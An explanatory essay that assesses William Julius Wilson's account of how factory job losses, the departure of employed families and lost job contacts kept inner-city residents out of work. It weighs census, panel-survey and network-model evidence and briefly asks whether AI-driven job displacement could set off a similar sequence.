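# Deindustrialisation, Inner-City Job Networks and AI Displacement: How Far William Julius Wilson's Account Applies

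## What happened to work in American inner cities, and what did Wilson say followed?

Deindustrialisation is a lasting fall in the number of manufacturing or mining jobs in a place. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the big cities of the American Northeast and Midwest lost much of their factory work, and their Black neighbourhoods suffered most. William Julius Wilson, a sociologist who taught at the University of Chicago and later at Harvard, gave one of the most influential accounts of what happened next. In his view, the people who stayed in these neighbourhoods lost their jobs and then, as working families moved out, lost the acquaintances who might have told them about other jobs, so joblessness led to more joblessness.

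Wilson made his argument in two books. *The Truly Disadvantaged* (1987) relied mainly on census and labour-force statistics, and *When Work Disappears* (1996) also drew on a large study of Chicago. His team surveyed about 2,500 residents and about 200 employers there in the late 1980s, as the economist Sheldon Danziger explained in a 1997 review, *Insight on the Inner City*, in Issues in Science and Technology.

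### The jobs that went

The central cities of the 33 most populous metropolitan areas lost 880,000 manufacturing jobs between 1947 and 1972, while their suburbs gained 2.5 million. The same cities lost another 867,000 jobs in retail and wholesale trade. The losses then accelerated, and New York, Chicago, Philadelphia and Detroit alone lost more than a million manufacturing and trade jobs between 1967 and 1976.

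New York lost about 600,000 manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1984 but gained nearly 700,000 in white-collar services. Other cities replaced fewer of the jobs they lost. Philadelphia lost 280,000 manufacturing jobs and gained 178,000 in white-collar services, while St Louis lost 127,000 and gained 51,000. Even where the totals balanced, the new jobs mostly went to other people. John Kasarda, whose research Wilson used, sorted industries by the average schooling of their workers. In New York, industries whose workers averaged less than twelve years of school lost 492,000 jobs between 1970 and 1984, while those averaging more than thirteen years gained 239,000. The largest educational group among white men in the central cities had at least some college, while the largest among Black men, except in the West, had not finished high school. Wilson cautioned that the average schooling of a workforce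 does not show what the job requires, but employers who take a diploma as a sign of ability will still shut out people without one.

Jobs for people with little schooling were growing nationally. Food and drink businesses added more than 2.1 million non-administrative jobs between 1975 and 1985. Nearly all the growth in such jobs was in suburbs and beyond, far from the neighbourhoods where poor Black workers lived. Economists call this distance between low-income workers and suitable jobs spatial mismatch.

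Black workers were also concentrated in the industries that closed the most plants, including cars, rubber and steel. When a firm moved, they were more likely than white workers to lose their jobs. In a sample of 2,380 Illinois firms that left central cities for the suburbs between 1975 and 1978, Black employment fell by 24.3% and white employment by 9.8%.

Wilson (1993), in *The New Urban Poverty and the Problem of Race*, reported on the jobs held by Black fathers without degrees in inner-city Chicago. Among those born between 1950 and 1955 who had jobs, the share working in manufacturing or construction fell from 72% in 1970 to 27% in 1987. Among those born in the following five years, it fell from 52% in 1978 to 28% in 1987. Many younger men found no work. Nationally, 79% of men aged 20 to 24 in the census category "Black and other races" had a job in 1955, compared with 58% in 1984. Among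 white men of that age, the share fell only from 80% to 78%.

The official unemployment rate misses much of this because, as Wilson pointed out in *Jobless Poverty*, it counts as unemployed only people who are actively looking for work. Wilson studied joblessness, the share of working-age people without a job, whether or not they are looking for one. Joblessness is concentrated when it is so common that many residents know few people in work. In the twelve Chicago districts with poverty rates above 40%, all of them overwhelmingly Black, only 35% of adults had a job in 1990. In seventeen other mainly Black districts of the city, 54% did, close to the 57% for Chicago as a whole. Any explanation has to account for this gap between mainly Black districts as well as the gap between Black and white residents.

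### The neighbourhoods before

Wilson uses Douglas, Grand Boulevard and Washington Park, three adjoining districts on Chicago's South Side, to illustrate the earlier ghetto. St. Clair Drake and Horace Cayton had described them in *Black Metropolis* (1945), calling them Bronzeville. Restrictive covenants, clauses in property deeds that barred Black buyers and tenants, confined doctors, teachers and lawyers to the same part of the city as labourers and the very poor. Drake and Cayton found "a few middle class blocks here and there" rather than a middle-class district. Families of different classes lived on different streets, and there was some antagonism between them, but they used the same shops, schools and parks.

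Segregation produced this arrangement, and Black workers could advance only so far. A reviewer in Boston Review complained that the contrast in Wilson's 1996 book implies a lost golden age and overlooks that New Deal labour laws excluded farm and domestic workers, many of them Black. Wilson's comparison depends only on most men having worked. In 1950, 69% of Bronzeville's males aged 14 and over had jobs, compared with 37% of those aged 16 and over in 1990. The reviewer also cited W. E. B. Du Bois's study of Philadelphia in the 1890s, where 78% of the Black residents of one desperately poor ward had paid work of some kind.

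Bronzeville also lost most of its residents. Grand Boulevard's population fell from 115,000 in 1950 to about 36,000 by the time of the book, and Washington Park's fell from 57,000 to 19,000 over the same period.

### Wilson's account in four steps

Wilson's argument can be divided into four steps, each of which can be judged on its own evidence.

1. Work leaves. Factories close or move out, and the jobs that replace them are in the suburbs or require more schooling than most residents have.
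2. Employed families leave. As housing elsewhere opens to them, professional families and then steadily employed working-class families move to better neighbourhoods.
3. Those who stay lose job contacts. They know fewer people who can tell them of a vacancy or recommend them for it.
4. Joblessness compounds and reaches the next generation. People without work cannot help their neighbours into work, and children grow up with few ties to anyone who has a steady job.

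The job losses already described are the evidence for step 1. Step 2 is a case of what demographers call selective out-migration, in which the people who leave are mainly those with better jobs, more schooling or more money. As evidence for it, Wilson compared the censuses of 1970 and 1980. In the five largest cities, New York, Chicago, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Detroit, the total population fell by 9% while the number of poor people rose by 22%. The population of extreme-poverty areas, census tracts where at least 40% of people are poor, grew much faster, by 161%. In 1980, 39% of poor Black residents of these cities lived in extreme-poverty areas, compared with 7% of poor non-Hispanic whites.

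Wilson's most direct evidence that people had left the inner city came from Chicago. In 1970, at least 30% of families were poor in eight of the city's 77 community areas, the districts sociologists use for its statistics. More than 90% of residents in these eight areas were Black. Over the next ten years, about 151,000 more Black residents moved out of these areas than moved in, but the number of poor families fell only from 26,940 to 26,259. Wilson concluded that most of those who left were not poor.

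That reading is reasonable, but the figures do not prove it. The number of poor families could also have stayed steady because some left while others became poor in their place. Danziger and Peter Gottschalk had already suggested that some neighbourhoods grew poorer because poor people moved in or existing residents lost income, and Wilson accepted that several processes were involved. After other researchers had carried out the first tests, Wilson conceded in 1993 that "no firm conclusions can be reached" on the relative weight of these causes.

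### Isolation, the buffer and concentration

Step 3 makes Wilson's account distinctive. Most people looking for work have an informal job network, made up of friends, relatives, neighbours and colleagues who tell them about jobs and recommend them to employers. A job contact is someone in that network who can do either. A referral is a recommendation from someone the employer knows. Wilson wrote that people in neighbourhoods where few families have regular work "experience a social isolation that excludes them from the job network system" found in other neighbourhoods. He used "social isolation" to mean a lack of sustained contact with people and institutions tied to regular work.

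Wilson used the idea to explain a finding by the economist David Ellwood that young Black people on Chicago's West Side were jobless as often as those on the South Side, although the West Side had far more employers. Ellwood took this as evidence against spatial mismatch. Wilson replied that a nearby factory is of little use to people who never hear that it is hiring. Workers who live elsewhere but know someone who works there may learn of the vacancy first. In Wilson's later fieldwork, one Chicago employer who was hesitant about Black walk-in applicants recalled hiring one because a neighbour had vouched for him.

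This is a plausible explanation of Ellwood's result, but at that stage it was an inference, because Wilson's 1987 chapter gives figures for neighbourhoods' poverty, unemployment and population but not for residents' contacts. Step 3 also does not necessarily follow from step 2, because a family that moves across town can keep in touch with its old neighbours. Wilson maintained that residents of the poorest areas seldom had sustained contact with friends or relatives in more stable parts of the city or in the suburbs. If they had kept those ties, out-migration might even have given them contacts in places with more jobs.

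Wilson's term "social buffer" is distinct from social isolation. It means the presence of enough working and professional families to cushion a neighbourhood when jobs disappear. These families keep shops and churches going through a recession, and children who see some adults out of work also see others leave for work each morning. Once these families have gone, a recession does more damage. Wilson thought this was why the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s hit the ghetto so hard. The number of Chicago community areas with unemployment of 15% or more rose from five in 1970 to twenty-five in 1980.

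Wilson used the term "concentration effects" for the added harm of living where most neighbours are also disadvantaged. According to Wilson, a poor family among jobless neighbours has worse prospects than an equally poor family among working ones. Since poor whites mostly lived outside poor areas, researchers who compared poor Black and poor white people without accounting for neighbourhood would wrongly attribute the effects of Black people's surroundings to their attitudes or abilities.

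Step 4 closes the loop, because every resident who loses a job is one fewer job contact for the rest. A neighbourhood can therefore keep declining after the factory closures have stopped. In *When work disappears*, a working paper that restates the book, Wilson (1998) traced the effects on the neighbourhood, the family and the individual, and argued that the three interact to pass the damage from parents to children.

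### What else was at work besides contacts

Wilson thought a jobless neighbourhood harms its residents in ways besides limiting their contacts. He described at least four, and often did not separate them clearly.

The loss of role models is the most familiar part of Wilson's account. He imagined a perceptive youngster who sees people dropping out of school but also sees others for whom school led to a job. Without the second group, staying on at school looks pointless. But he thought losing institutions did more harm than losing role models. Shops, banks, churches and block clubs need customers and members with money, and when these institutions disappear, the neighbourhood loses much of the informal supervision that keeps its streets safe.

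Wilson made a separate argument about marriage. He and his co-authors counted the employed men for every hundred women of the same age and found that this ratio had dropped sharply among Black Americans in every region except the West. They linked the drop to the rise in the share of Black families headed by women, from nearly 25% in 1965 to 43% in 1980. The West fits this explanation badly, because families headed by women multiplied there even though the ratio barely changed. Wilson attributed that increase to an inflow of fairly well-off migrants with high rates of divorce and separation.

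Wilson also discussed skills and working habits. Of the 25,500 Black and Hispanic pupils who entered the ninth grade in Chicago's segregated, non-selective high schools and should have finished in 1984, about 9,500 graduated, though some of the others had moved away. Only 2,000 of the graduates could read at the national average or better. Wilson thought that punctuality comes partly from living among people who keep regular hours, so a young person from a jobless neighbourhood may start a first job badly and soon lose it.

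Which channel matters most has practical consequences. Someone with a good work record and no contacts needs an introduction, but the same introduction may get someone whom the schools failed little more than an interview. High joblessness in a poor neighbourhood is not evidence for one channel over another, because any of them would lead to it.

### Culture, race and the remedies

Wilson wrote against a popular rival explanation, the "culture of poverty". The anthropologist Oscar Lewis had argued that poor people adapt to their position by developing values that persist even if their circumstances improve. Lewis held that slum children absorb these values by the age of six or seven and can then no longer take full advantage of better opportunities. American conservatives applied the idea to the ghetto and, in the 1980s, added that welfare had made matters worse.

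Wilson accepted that some residents behaved in ways that put employers off, but he argued that habits are a response to the opportunities people have and will change when those opportunities do, though some might linger for a time. If steady work returned to a neighbourhood, he expected behaviour to change, whereas the culture-of-poverty thesis implies that many people would pass up the jobs. When the journalist Nicholas Lemann traced ghetto culture to the sharecropping South, Wilson cited research showing that Black people who had moved north from the South were more often in work, and less often on welfare, than those born in northern cities.

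Wilson was almost as wary of explanations based on present-day racism. He argued that past discrimination had put Black workers in the most vulnerable jobs and districts, but that conditions in the ghetto worsened after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, while a Black middle class was growing. Hochschild (2017) challenged this emphasis on class in *Race, Class, Politics, and the Disappearance of Work*, citing evidence that race and class are each independently associated with the loss of work. Wilson himself gave more weight to employers' prejudice in the 1990s, after his team had interviewed employers.

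His remedies followed from putting jobs first. In 1987 Wilson proposed:

- economic policy aimed at growth and a tight labour market, in which employers have to compete for workers;
- training, apprenticeships and help with relocation, with temporary public jobs for those whom private firms would not take at once;
- child care, family allowances and a guaranteed minimum of child support.

Wilson wanted these programmes to be open to everyone. Measures for the poor or for minorities would continue as a secondary part of the plan, protected by the popularity of the universal programmes. He called this the "hidden agenda". He doubted that training or compulsory work for welfare recipients could achieve much while vacancies were scarce, and cited the economist Robert Reischauer's warning that such schemes may find jobs for one group of jobless people by displacing another nearly as badly off.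 The warning also applies to job contacts, because a referral can affect who gets a vacancy without adding to the number of vacancies.

By 1996 Wilson wanted the government to provide jobs of last resort. A summary of his book from San Diego State University lists his proposals as a new version of the Works Progress Administration, the public employment programme of the 1930s, transport to outlying jobs, and training and work for new high school graduates. In his review in Issues in Science and Technology, Danziger found no fault with Wilson's logic but thought the proposals had almost no chance politically.

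Wilson put little faith in rebuilding the neighbourhoods themselves. He favoured aid to particular people over place-based policy, which directs aid at an area, for example through tax credits for hiring there. He did not claim that his 1987 programme would revive the inner city or end its isolation, and he expected residents who gained money and schooling to move out, as earlier leavers had done.

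Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of whether the same sequence could start again in other places and occupations. The first step would be displacement, the loss of a job or of the openings in an occupation because people no longer do the work, or no longer do it there. AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, and it does not measure jobs lost. If AI does displace the main occupations of a town or neighbourhood, will the people who stay there also lose the contacts who could help them into other work?

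## Did the departure of better-off residents cause the joblessness?

Wilson's Chicago figures could not show which of three changes did most to make districts poorer: better-off people moving out, poor people moving in, or residents losing income. If 100 poor families and 100 better-off families leave a district in the ten years between censuses, and another 100 better-off families stay but become poor, the second census will show as many poor families as the first and 200 fewer better-off ones. The totals would be the same if 200 better-off families had left and nothing else had changed.

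The sociologist Lincoln Quillian pointed out in *Migration Patterns and the Growth of High-Poverty Neighborhoods, 1970–1990* (1998) that every study comparing two censuses has this weakness. He argued that only data on the same families over time could separate the three.

Departures could also raise a neighbourhood's jobless rate in two ways. When people with jobs leave, the rate rises even if nobody who stays loses work. It rises further if those who stay then find it harder to get jobs, and Wilson's account depends on this second effect.

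### How far joblessness rose

Until 2002, the evidence on neighbourhood joblessness came mostly from Chicago and Detroit and often counted students and retired people as jobless. *The Decline of Male Employment in Low-Income Black Neighborhoods, 1950–1990* (Quillian, 2002) studied working-age men in 49 metropolitan areas, using census tracts of about 4,000 people. It classed a tract as low-income if its income per person was in the lowest fifth, and as Black if more than 80% of its residents were Black.

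In low-income Black tracts, the share of men without a job rose from about 25% in 1950 to about 44% in 1990. It rose in all 37 metropolitan areas that had at least 10,000 Black men in such tracts in 1950. The share hardly changed between 1960 and 1970, then rose almost 15 percentage points by 1980, which supports Wilson's view that the 1970s were the turning point. Joblessness rose much less in other kinds of tract. Excluding men still in school did not remove the difference, and nearly two-thirds of the jobless men in low-income Black tracts in 1990 were over 24.

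Wilson's phrase "jobless ghettos" overstates the case. In 1990, more than half the men in low-income Black tracts had jobs, as did 48% of men in the Black tracts that were among the poorest 5% of all tracts. So most men who stayed in these neighbourhoods had some neighbours with jobs.

### Factories or moving vans?

To look for causes, Quillian used a fixed-effects model, which compares each metropolitan area with itself at different dates. Detroit may always have had more joblessness than Seattle for reasons that never change. The model gives each area its own constant to absorb such lasting differences, and each census year another constant to absorb changes common to all areas. The model then shows whether joblessness rose more in areas where manufacturing shrank more, or where more Black residents moved to other kinds of neighbourhood. In outline:

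joblessness in low-income Black tracts = area constant + year constant + *b* × manufacturing's share of jobs + effects of the other measures + error

Quillian estimated the model on 147 observations from 47 metropolitan areas between 1960 and 1990. The estimate of *b* was −0.48, so a 10-percentage-point fall in manufacturing's share of jobs was associated with a 4.8-point rise in joblessness.

The year constants show how much of the rise in joblessness the model explains. Before Quillian added any other measures, joblessness was 14.6 points higher in 1980 than in 1960. Adding them reduced the unexplained gap by about a third, to 10.0 points. The gap between 1960 and 1990 fell by nearly half, from 17.0 points to 8.9. Quillian credited these reductions to manufacturing. All the added measures produced them together, but manufacturing was the only one of the main explanations with a statistically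 significant effect.

Quillian measured migration by the shares of the area's Black population living in mainly white tracts, racially mixed tracts and suburbs. The model also included the central city's share of the total population, to capture suburbanisation, and its shares of manufacturing jobs and of all jobs, to capture spatial mismatch. None of these variables was significant. Quillian concluded that changes in the kinds of jobs available mattered more than changes in where jobs or people were.

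That conclusion is stronger for some measures than for others. The estimate for Black residents in white tracts was almost exactly zero, but its standard error was 0.244. At the usual 95% level, a 10-point rise in their share could have gone with anything from nearly 5 points less joblessness to nearly 5 points more, so the data cannot exclude an effect as large as the one estimated for manufacturing. The estimate for Black residents in suburbs is more informative, because a 10-point rise in their share could have added at most about 0.4 points. The manufacturing estimate is also imprecise. A 10-point fall in manufacturing could plausibly have added between 0.7 and 9 points of joblessness.

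One migration measure did reach significance in Quillian's Model 3, a later version that adds the jobless rate in the rest of the metropolitan area and a measure of how far apart employed and jobless men lived. A 10-point rise in the share of Black residents living in racially mixed tracts was associated with 1.2 points more joblessness in low-income Black tracts. This is the direction Wilson would expect, but the result was barely significant, and it lost significance once Quillian added terms for the combined effects of segregation and other conditions. With three measures of Black migration in three versions of the model, one of the nine estimates could easily be significant by chance. The result is weak evidence for Wilson, and the effect would be small even if it were real.

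### Employed and jobless men lived further apart

The growing separation of employed and jobless men is better evidence for Wilson. Quillian measured it with the index of dissimilarity, the share of people who would have to move for every tract to have the same mix. It runs from 0, an even spread, to 1, complete separation. Among Black tracts, the index rose from 0.11 in 1950 to 0.19 in 1990. Excluding men in school removed the apparent increase among white and mixed tracts but not among Black ones.

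This separation also predicts joblessness. In Model 3, a rise of 0.1 in the index for the whole metropolitan area went with about 5 points more joblessness in low-income Black tracts. One would expect this pattern if workers were moving away from jobless neighbours.

The size and timing of the change fit this explanation less well. The average index for whole metropolitan areas rose only from 0.24 in 1960 to 0.27 in 1990. Multiplying that increase by Quillian's estimate gives roughly 1.6 points of extra joblessness, out of a total rise of 17 points. Within Black tracts, the index had reached 0.17 by 1970 and rose by only 0.01 in the following decade, when joblessness rose fastest. The averages for Black tracts cover 18 metropolitan areas in 1950 and 28 in 1990, so part of the increase may come from the change in the sample.

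Joblessness in the wider area was also a strong predictor. Each extra percentage point of male joblessness outside the poorest tracts was associated with two extra points in low-income Black tracts. Once Quillian controlled for it, manufacturing no longer had a significant effect of its own. Factory losses seem to have hurt these neighbourhoods mainly by weakening employment across the metropolitan area.

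The index is also limited as evidence of migration because it can rise when nobody moves. For example, a plant closure that puts more people out of work in one tract than in another can increase the measured separation between employed and jobless men.

### How racial segregation concentrates a loss

The sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton built their rival account on this possibility. They argued that racial segregation confines any loss of Black income to a few neighbourhoods, which become very poor whether or not better-off residents leave.

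Massey (1990), in *American Apartheid*, showed how this works with an imaginary city of 128,000 people in 16 equal neighbourhoods. A quarter of the population is Black. One in five Black residents and one in ten white residents are poor, and poor people live only on one side of town. Massey then raised Black poverty from 20% to 30%, roughly what happened in Chicago and New York during the 1970s, and left white poverty unchanged.

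Without racial segregation, poor Black residents live among poor white ones, and the loss of income raises the poverty rate in their neighbourhoods from 25% to 30%. With complete segregation, all 6,400 poor Black residents start out in two neighbourhoods with a total of 16,000 people, so the poverty rate there is 40%. The loss of income raises the number of poor to 9,600 and the rate to 60%. The index of segregation between poor and non-poor Black residents also rises, from 0.625 to 0.714, although no middle-class family has left the ghetto.

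Massey's model shows that poverty can become concentrated without middle-class departure. The model leaves departure out, so it cannot show how much there was. Massey did not deny that some middle-class Black families had moved, but he argued that they were too few to explain the change. In real cities, Black residents with more schooling and income were about as segregated from white people as poorer ones were. *Urban Poverty Study Disputes Role of ‘Black Flight’* (Snider, 1990) reports that Massey and Mitchell Eggers studied 60 metropolitan areas and found that segregation by income among Black residents rose during the 1970s but remained lower than among white people or other minorities.

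Tests on actual cities have supported the theory less than the arithmetic might suggest. If segregation concentrates job losses, a rise in joblessness across a metropolitan area should harm low-income Black tracts more where segregation is higher. Quillian tested for this and found no significant effect. Sanders Korenman, John Sjaastad and Paul Jargowsky reanalysed Massey and Eggers's data and also found little sign of such an interaction for poverty.

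Changes in segregation also cannot explain the timing, since racial segregation fell slightly between 1970 and 1990 while the number of very poor neighbourhoods grew. Massey's argument, however, requires only that segregation be high when incomes fall, not that it be rising, and in Chicago the segregation index between Black and white residents was still 0.906 in 1980. Like Wilson's account, it also depends on something else reducing incomes first.

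### Following the families that moved

Jargowsky produced the most thorough national counts of poor neighbourhoods. According to PRB, a demographic research organisation, the number of people living in high-poverty neighbourhoods rose from a little over 4 million in 1970 to 8 million in 1990. Quillian reports that their share of the urban population rose from 3% to 4.5%.

Jargowsky also measured how far Black households had sorted themselves by income, using an index that is 0 when every neighbourhood has the same average income and 1 when each contains households of only one income level. Across 110 metropolitan areas, the index rose from 0.34 in 1970 to 0.48 in 1990. Massey and Eggers themselves concluded in 1993 that segregation by income among Black residents had grown "quite sharply". Reynolds Farley had found no such increase during the 1970s, but his study covered only 21 metropolitan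 areas, and Jargowsky argued that Farley's measure mixed up changes in incomes with changes in where people lived.

These figures still come from censuses. To find out who moved, researchers used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that began in 1968 with about 5,000 American families and interviewed them every year. *Black Migration, Segregation, and the Spatial Concentration of Poverty* (Massey and Gross, 1993) used this survey and found little sign that middle-class flight had concentrated Black poverty. It pointed instead to poor people moving into poor Black neighbourhoods, middle-class white people leaving Black and mixed areas, and Black residents of segregated areas becoming poor. *Migration, segregation, and the geographic concentration of poverty* (Massey, Gross and Shibuya, 1994) also rejected middle-class flight but, unlike the earlier paper, found little support for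 residents becoming poor as the cause. It attributed the concentration to segregation in the housing market.

Part of their case was that poor Black people left poor neighbourhoods more often than better-off Black people did. Wilson's claim, however, was about people who leave the ghetto. Quillian objected that the comparison counted every move out of a poor tract, and that most of these moves ended in another poor Black tract. Poor people move more often because they are more likely to rent.

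Quillian's second objection was to the use of moving rates. Suppose 80% of people live in poor neighbourhoods, and each year 30% of them move to better ones while 55% of people in better neighbourhoods move to poor ones. After a year, the share living in poor neighbourhoods falls to 67%, even though people in better neighbourhoods were more likely to move, because so many more people started in poor ones. Moving rates alone therefore cannot show whether a neighbourhood is gaining or losing people.

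Quillian counted net flows instead. The table shows the yearly flow of non-poor Black residents into neighbourhoods that were less than 30% Black and less than 20% poor, as a percentage of the whole Black population. An asterisk marks a statistically significant estimate. The totals also include families that crossed the poverty line.

| Cause of the flow | 1970–74 | 1979–84 | 1985–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
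| People moved | −0.05 | +0.41* | +0.50* |
| The neighbourhood changed around them | −0.54* | −0.12* | −0.25* |
| Total | −0.46 | +0.31* | +0.24 |

Wilson was right that better-off Black families were leaving. In the 1980s, they were moving into better-off white neighbourhoods fast enough to raise their numbers there by 35–45% in ten years, while the net movement of poor Black families was close to zero. But white residents then left many of these neighbourhoods or stopped moving in, so the areas became poorer and more heavily Black, and the share of Black people living in white areas rose only slowly. This explains how Wilson could see departures while Massey and Denton saw little change in segregation.

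The migration flows support Wilson's account less well in the poorest neighbourhoods. Estimates of better-off Black residents' movement out of extremely poor Black tracts were small and never statistically significant. The number of better-off residents in such tracts rose in the 1980s because poverty spread to areas where they already lived. During the recession of the early 1980s, many residents of moderately poor Black neighbourhoods also became poor, which pushed some of those areas towards extreme poverty. All three ways in which neighbourhoods became poorer seem to have contributed, at different times and in different places.

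The survey gave Quillian no usable data on neighbourhoods for 1975 to 1978, in the middle of the decade when joblessness rose most. The estimate for the early 1970s also depends on the method, since a simpler way of classifying neighbourhoods gives a significant movement into white areas then too. Outside the recession, Quillian found no consistent increase in poverty among people who stayed in poor neighbourhoods. This counts against blaming factory closures alone, although Quillian noted that people may have left to follow jobs.

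Crowder and South (2005), in *Race, Class, and Changing Patterns of Migration between Poor and Nonpoor Neighborhoods*, found that Black and white households became more alike between 1970 and 1997 in how often they moved between poor and non-poor areas. Much of this convergence came from changes in the households and their cities, but race still mattered.

### What remains of Wilson's second step

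The two accounts can both be partly true. *Poverty concentration in an affluent city*, a study of Hong Kong, notes that Jargowsky reached that view in his 1997 book *Poverty and Place*. Quillian later found that segregation by race and by income within each race both concentrate poverty. Chicago Policy Review's *The Mystery of Concentrated Poverty* describes a third factor Quillian identified, the separation of Black and Hispanic people from middle- and high-income members of other groups.

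Events after 1990 also suggest that jobs and incomes matter a great deal. The Brookings Institution (2003) reported that the number of people in high-poverty neighbourhoods fell by 24%, or 2.5 million, during the 1990s. The Century Foundation's *Architecture of Segregation* links the fall to a long spell of unemployment near 4%, along with tax credits for low earners and a higher minimum wage, and describes a rapid return of concentrated poverty after 2000. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much of the fall was due to jobs, but the fall does show that the growth of these neighbourhoods was reversible.

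Wilson's second step therefore accurately describes who moved, at least in the 1980s, and helps explain concentrated poverty, but it is a much weaker explanation of joblessness. The evidence that lost manufacturing jobs caused it is stronger. The measured effect of departures is modest at most, though the estimates are too rough to rule out a larger one.

This weakens the link between steps 2 and 3, but not the rest of the argument. A resident can lose employed neighbours when those neighbours move away or lose their jobs. If layoffs caused most of this loss, a neighbourhood could lose its job contacts even if nobody moved away.

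## How can losing employed contacts keep a person out of work?

A jobless person whose neighbours are also jobless can still answer advertisements, ask at the factory gate or visit an employment office. Wilson's third step therefore holds only if employed contacts provide something these methods do not. They may pass on news of openings that the job seeker would otherwise miss, or vouch for someone whom an employer cannot easily judge. Most of the theory comes from mathematical models, which show what follows from certain assumptions but not how large the effects are in real places.

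### Why acquaintances hear of different jobs

In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1973) defined the strength of a tie by how much time two people spend together, how intense their feelings are, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. Close friends are strong ties, and acquaintances are weak ones.

Suppose Ann is close to both Ben and Carol. She spends a lot of time with each, so Ben and Carol will probably meet, and since close friends tend to be alike, they will probably get on. Strong ties therefore form clusters in which most people know each other and hear the same news. A bridge is a tie that provides the only path between two clusters. It is almost always weak, because a strong tie would soon lead to other links between them.

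Granovetter found some support for this in an experiment in which white Americans tried to get a booklet to a Black stranger through a chain of personal contacts. The booklet reached the stranger in 50% of chains where the first white sender to pass it to a Black person chose an acquaintance, but in only 26% where that sender chose a friend.

Granovetter also studied professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. His book *Getting a Job* (1974) covers all 282 men in the study, and 56% of those sampled had found their job through a personal contact, according to PMI's *Strong results from weak ties* (2019). He asked 54 of the men who had used a contact how often they had been seeing that person. 17% had done so at least twice a week, 56% less often but more than once a year, and 28% once a year or less. Some contacts were old college friends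 or former colleagues whom the job changer had almost forgotten.

These figures do not prove that weak ties are better. Most people have far more acquaintances than close friends, so acquaintances might provide most job leads even if each was less useful than a friend. Granovetter acknowledged this objection but had no data to settle it. Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* notes that researchers lacked causal evidence for nearly 50 years. Granovetter's job changers were also middle-class, so his study cannot show how poor and jobless people find work.

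Granovetter also found that news of a job usually reached people through short chains of contacts. In 39% of cases the job changer already knew the employer, and in another 45% there was one person between them. The few who heard through longer chains tended to be young and at risk of unemployment, and their contacts were much less likely to have put in a word for them. Granovetter compared such news to a newspaper advertisement, which tells people about a job without recommending them for it. A resident whose friends are all out of work may still hear of a vacancy, but probably without a referral.

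Granovetter's definition of a tie also narrows Wilson's claim, because it excludes neighbours who merely nod to each other in the street. Employed neighbours may set an example or keep the local shops open, but they are job contacts only for the people they talk to.

### Why employers rely on referrals

Before hiring someone, employers often cannot tell how well that person will work. In *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes*, the economist James Montgomery (1991) built a model in which a referral helps them guess. Productive workers tend to know other productive workers, so a firm that is happy with an employee has reason to hire that employee's acquaintances.

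Hiring through referrals can lower the wages offered to workers who have no one to recommend them, which economists call a lemons effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 100 young workers are productive. Firms hire 40 of the 100 through referrals, and 32 of those 40 are productive because good employees mostly recommend people like themselves. Only 18 of the remaining 60 are productive, so an employer who picks one of them at random has a 30% chance of getting a productive worker, compared with 50% if no one had been hired through referrals. Firms will therefore offer all 60 lower wages, including the 18 who are productive.

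*Social Networks, Employee Selection and Labor Market Outcomes* (Hensvik and Nordström Skans, 2012) tested the theory with employment records and test scores, and found that firms' new recruits were more likely to have links to high-aptitude employees. Referrals are also common. Bentolila, Michelacci and Suarez report that in the American studies Montgomery surveyed, between 24% and 74% of workers had found their jobs through friends or relatives, depending on occupation and place.

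However, everyone in Montgomery's model has a job, as Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson (2020) point out in *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets*. The model can explain why people without contacts earn less, but not why they would be out of work.

In Bolte and colleagues' model, there can be more workers than jobs. Each firm has one employee about to retire, who recommends one young worker. The firm either hires that person or picks someone from a pool of other applicants, which includes people nobody recommended and people other firms have turned down. Someone without contacts therefore misses an early chance of a job and then has to compete from this pool, which employers value less. If retiring workers mostly recommend members of their own group, a group with few jobs in one generation will receive few referrals in the next. This is one way joblessness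 could pass from parents to children, as in Wilson's fourth step, even if the children are just as able as others.

### What happens when contacts compete for the same news

The economists Antoni Calvó-Armengol and Matthew Jackson built the model closest to Wilson's account. It leaves out employers' judgement and deals only with news of jobs. In Calvó-Armengol and Jackson's *The Effects of Social Networks on Employment and Inequality* (2004), the same things happen in every period:

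1. Each person hears of an opening with probability *a*.
2. A jobless person who hears of one takes it. An employed person passes the news to one jobless contact, chosen at random. If all their contacts have jobs, the news goes to waste.
3. Each employed person then loses their job with probability *b*.

A job seeker therefore gains from having employed contacts, and loses if those contacts know other people who are also looking for work.

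A simplified calculation for a single month shows how much each of these matters. Take a job seeker with five contacts, a share *e* of whom have jobs. Each employed contact has a 5% chance of hearing of an opening during the month, so *a* = 0.05. Each contact also knows four other people, who are jobless with probability *q* = 1 − *e*. The chance that a given contact passes an opening to this job seeker is:

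*a* × *e* × (1 − (1 − *q*)⁵) / (5*q*)

The first two terms give the chance that the contact has a job and hears of an opening. The fraction is the chance that the news goes to this job seeker rather than a rival. It assumes that each of the contact's five acquaintances is jobless with probability *q*. Someone will want the news unless all five have jobs, so the chance that someone wants it is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵. Each of the five is equally likely to receive it, so we divide by 5. We also divide by *q* because we already know that this job seeker is jobless.

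If 90% of contacts have jobs, the fraction is 0.82 and the chance per contact is about 3.7%. The chance of hearing from at least one of the five is 1 − (1 − 0.037)⁵, or about 17%. If only 56% of contacts have jobs (*e* = 0.56), matching the 44% of men without jobs in low-income Black neighbourhoods in 1990, that chance falls to about 6%. The table shows the two causes of the fall separately and adds a case in which openings become scarcer.

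| Case | Contacts with jobs | Chance that the job seeker gets the news and not a rival | Chance of hearing of a job that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most contacts employed | 90% | 82% | 17% |
| Fewer informants only | 56% | 82% | 11% |
| More rivals only | 90% | 43% | 9% |
| Fewer informants and more rivals | 56% | 43% | 6% |
| Most contacts employed, half as many openings | 90% | 82% | 9% |

Competition from the extra job seekers lowers a person's chance of hearing about a job slightly more than the loss of employed contacts does. If the odds are the same every month, a job seeker in the first case has about a one in ten chance of going a year without hearing of a job through a contact. When only 56% of contacts have jobs, the chance is nearly one in two.

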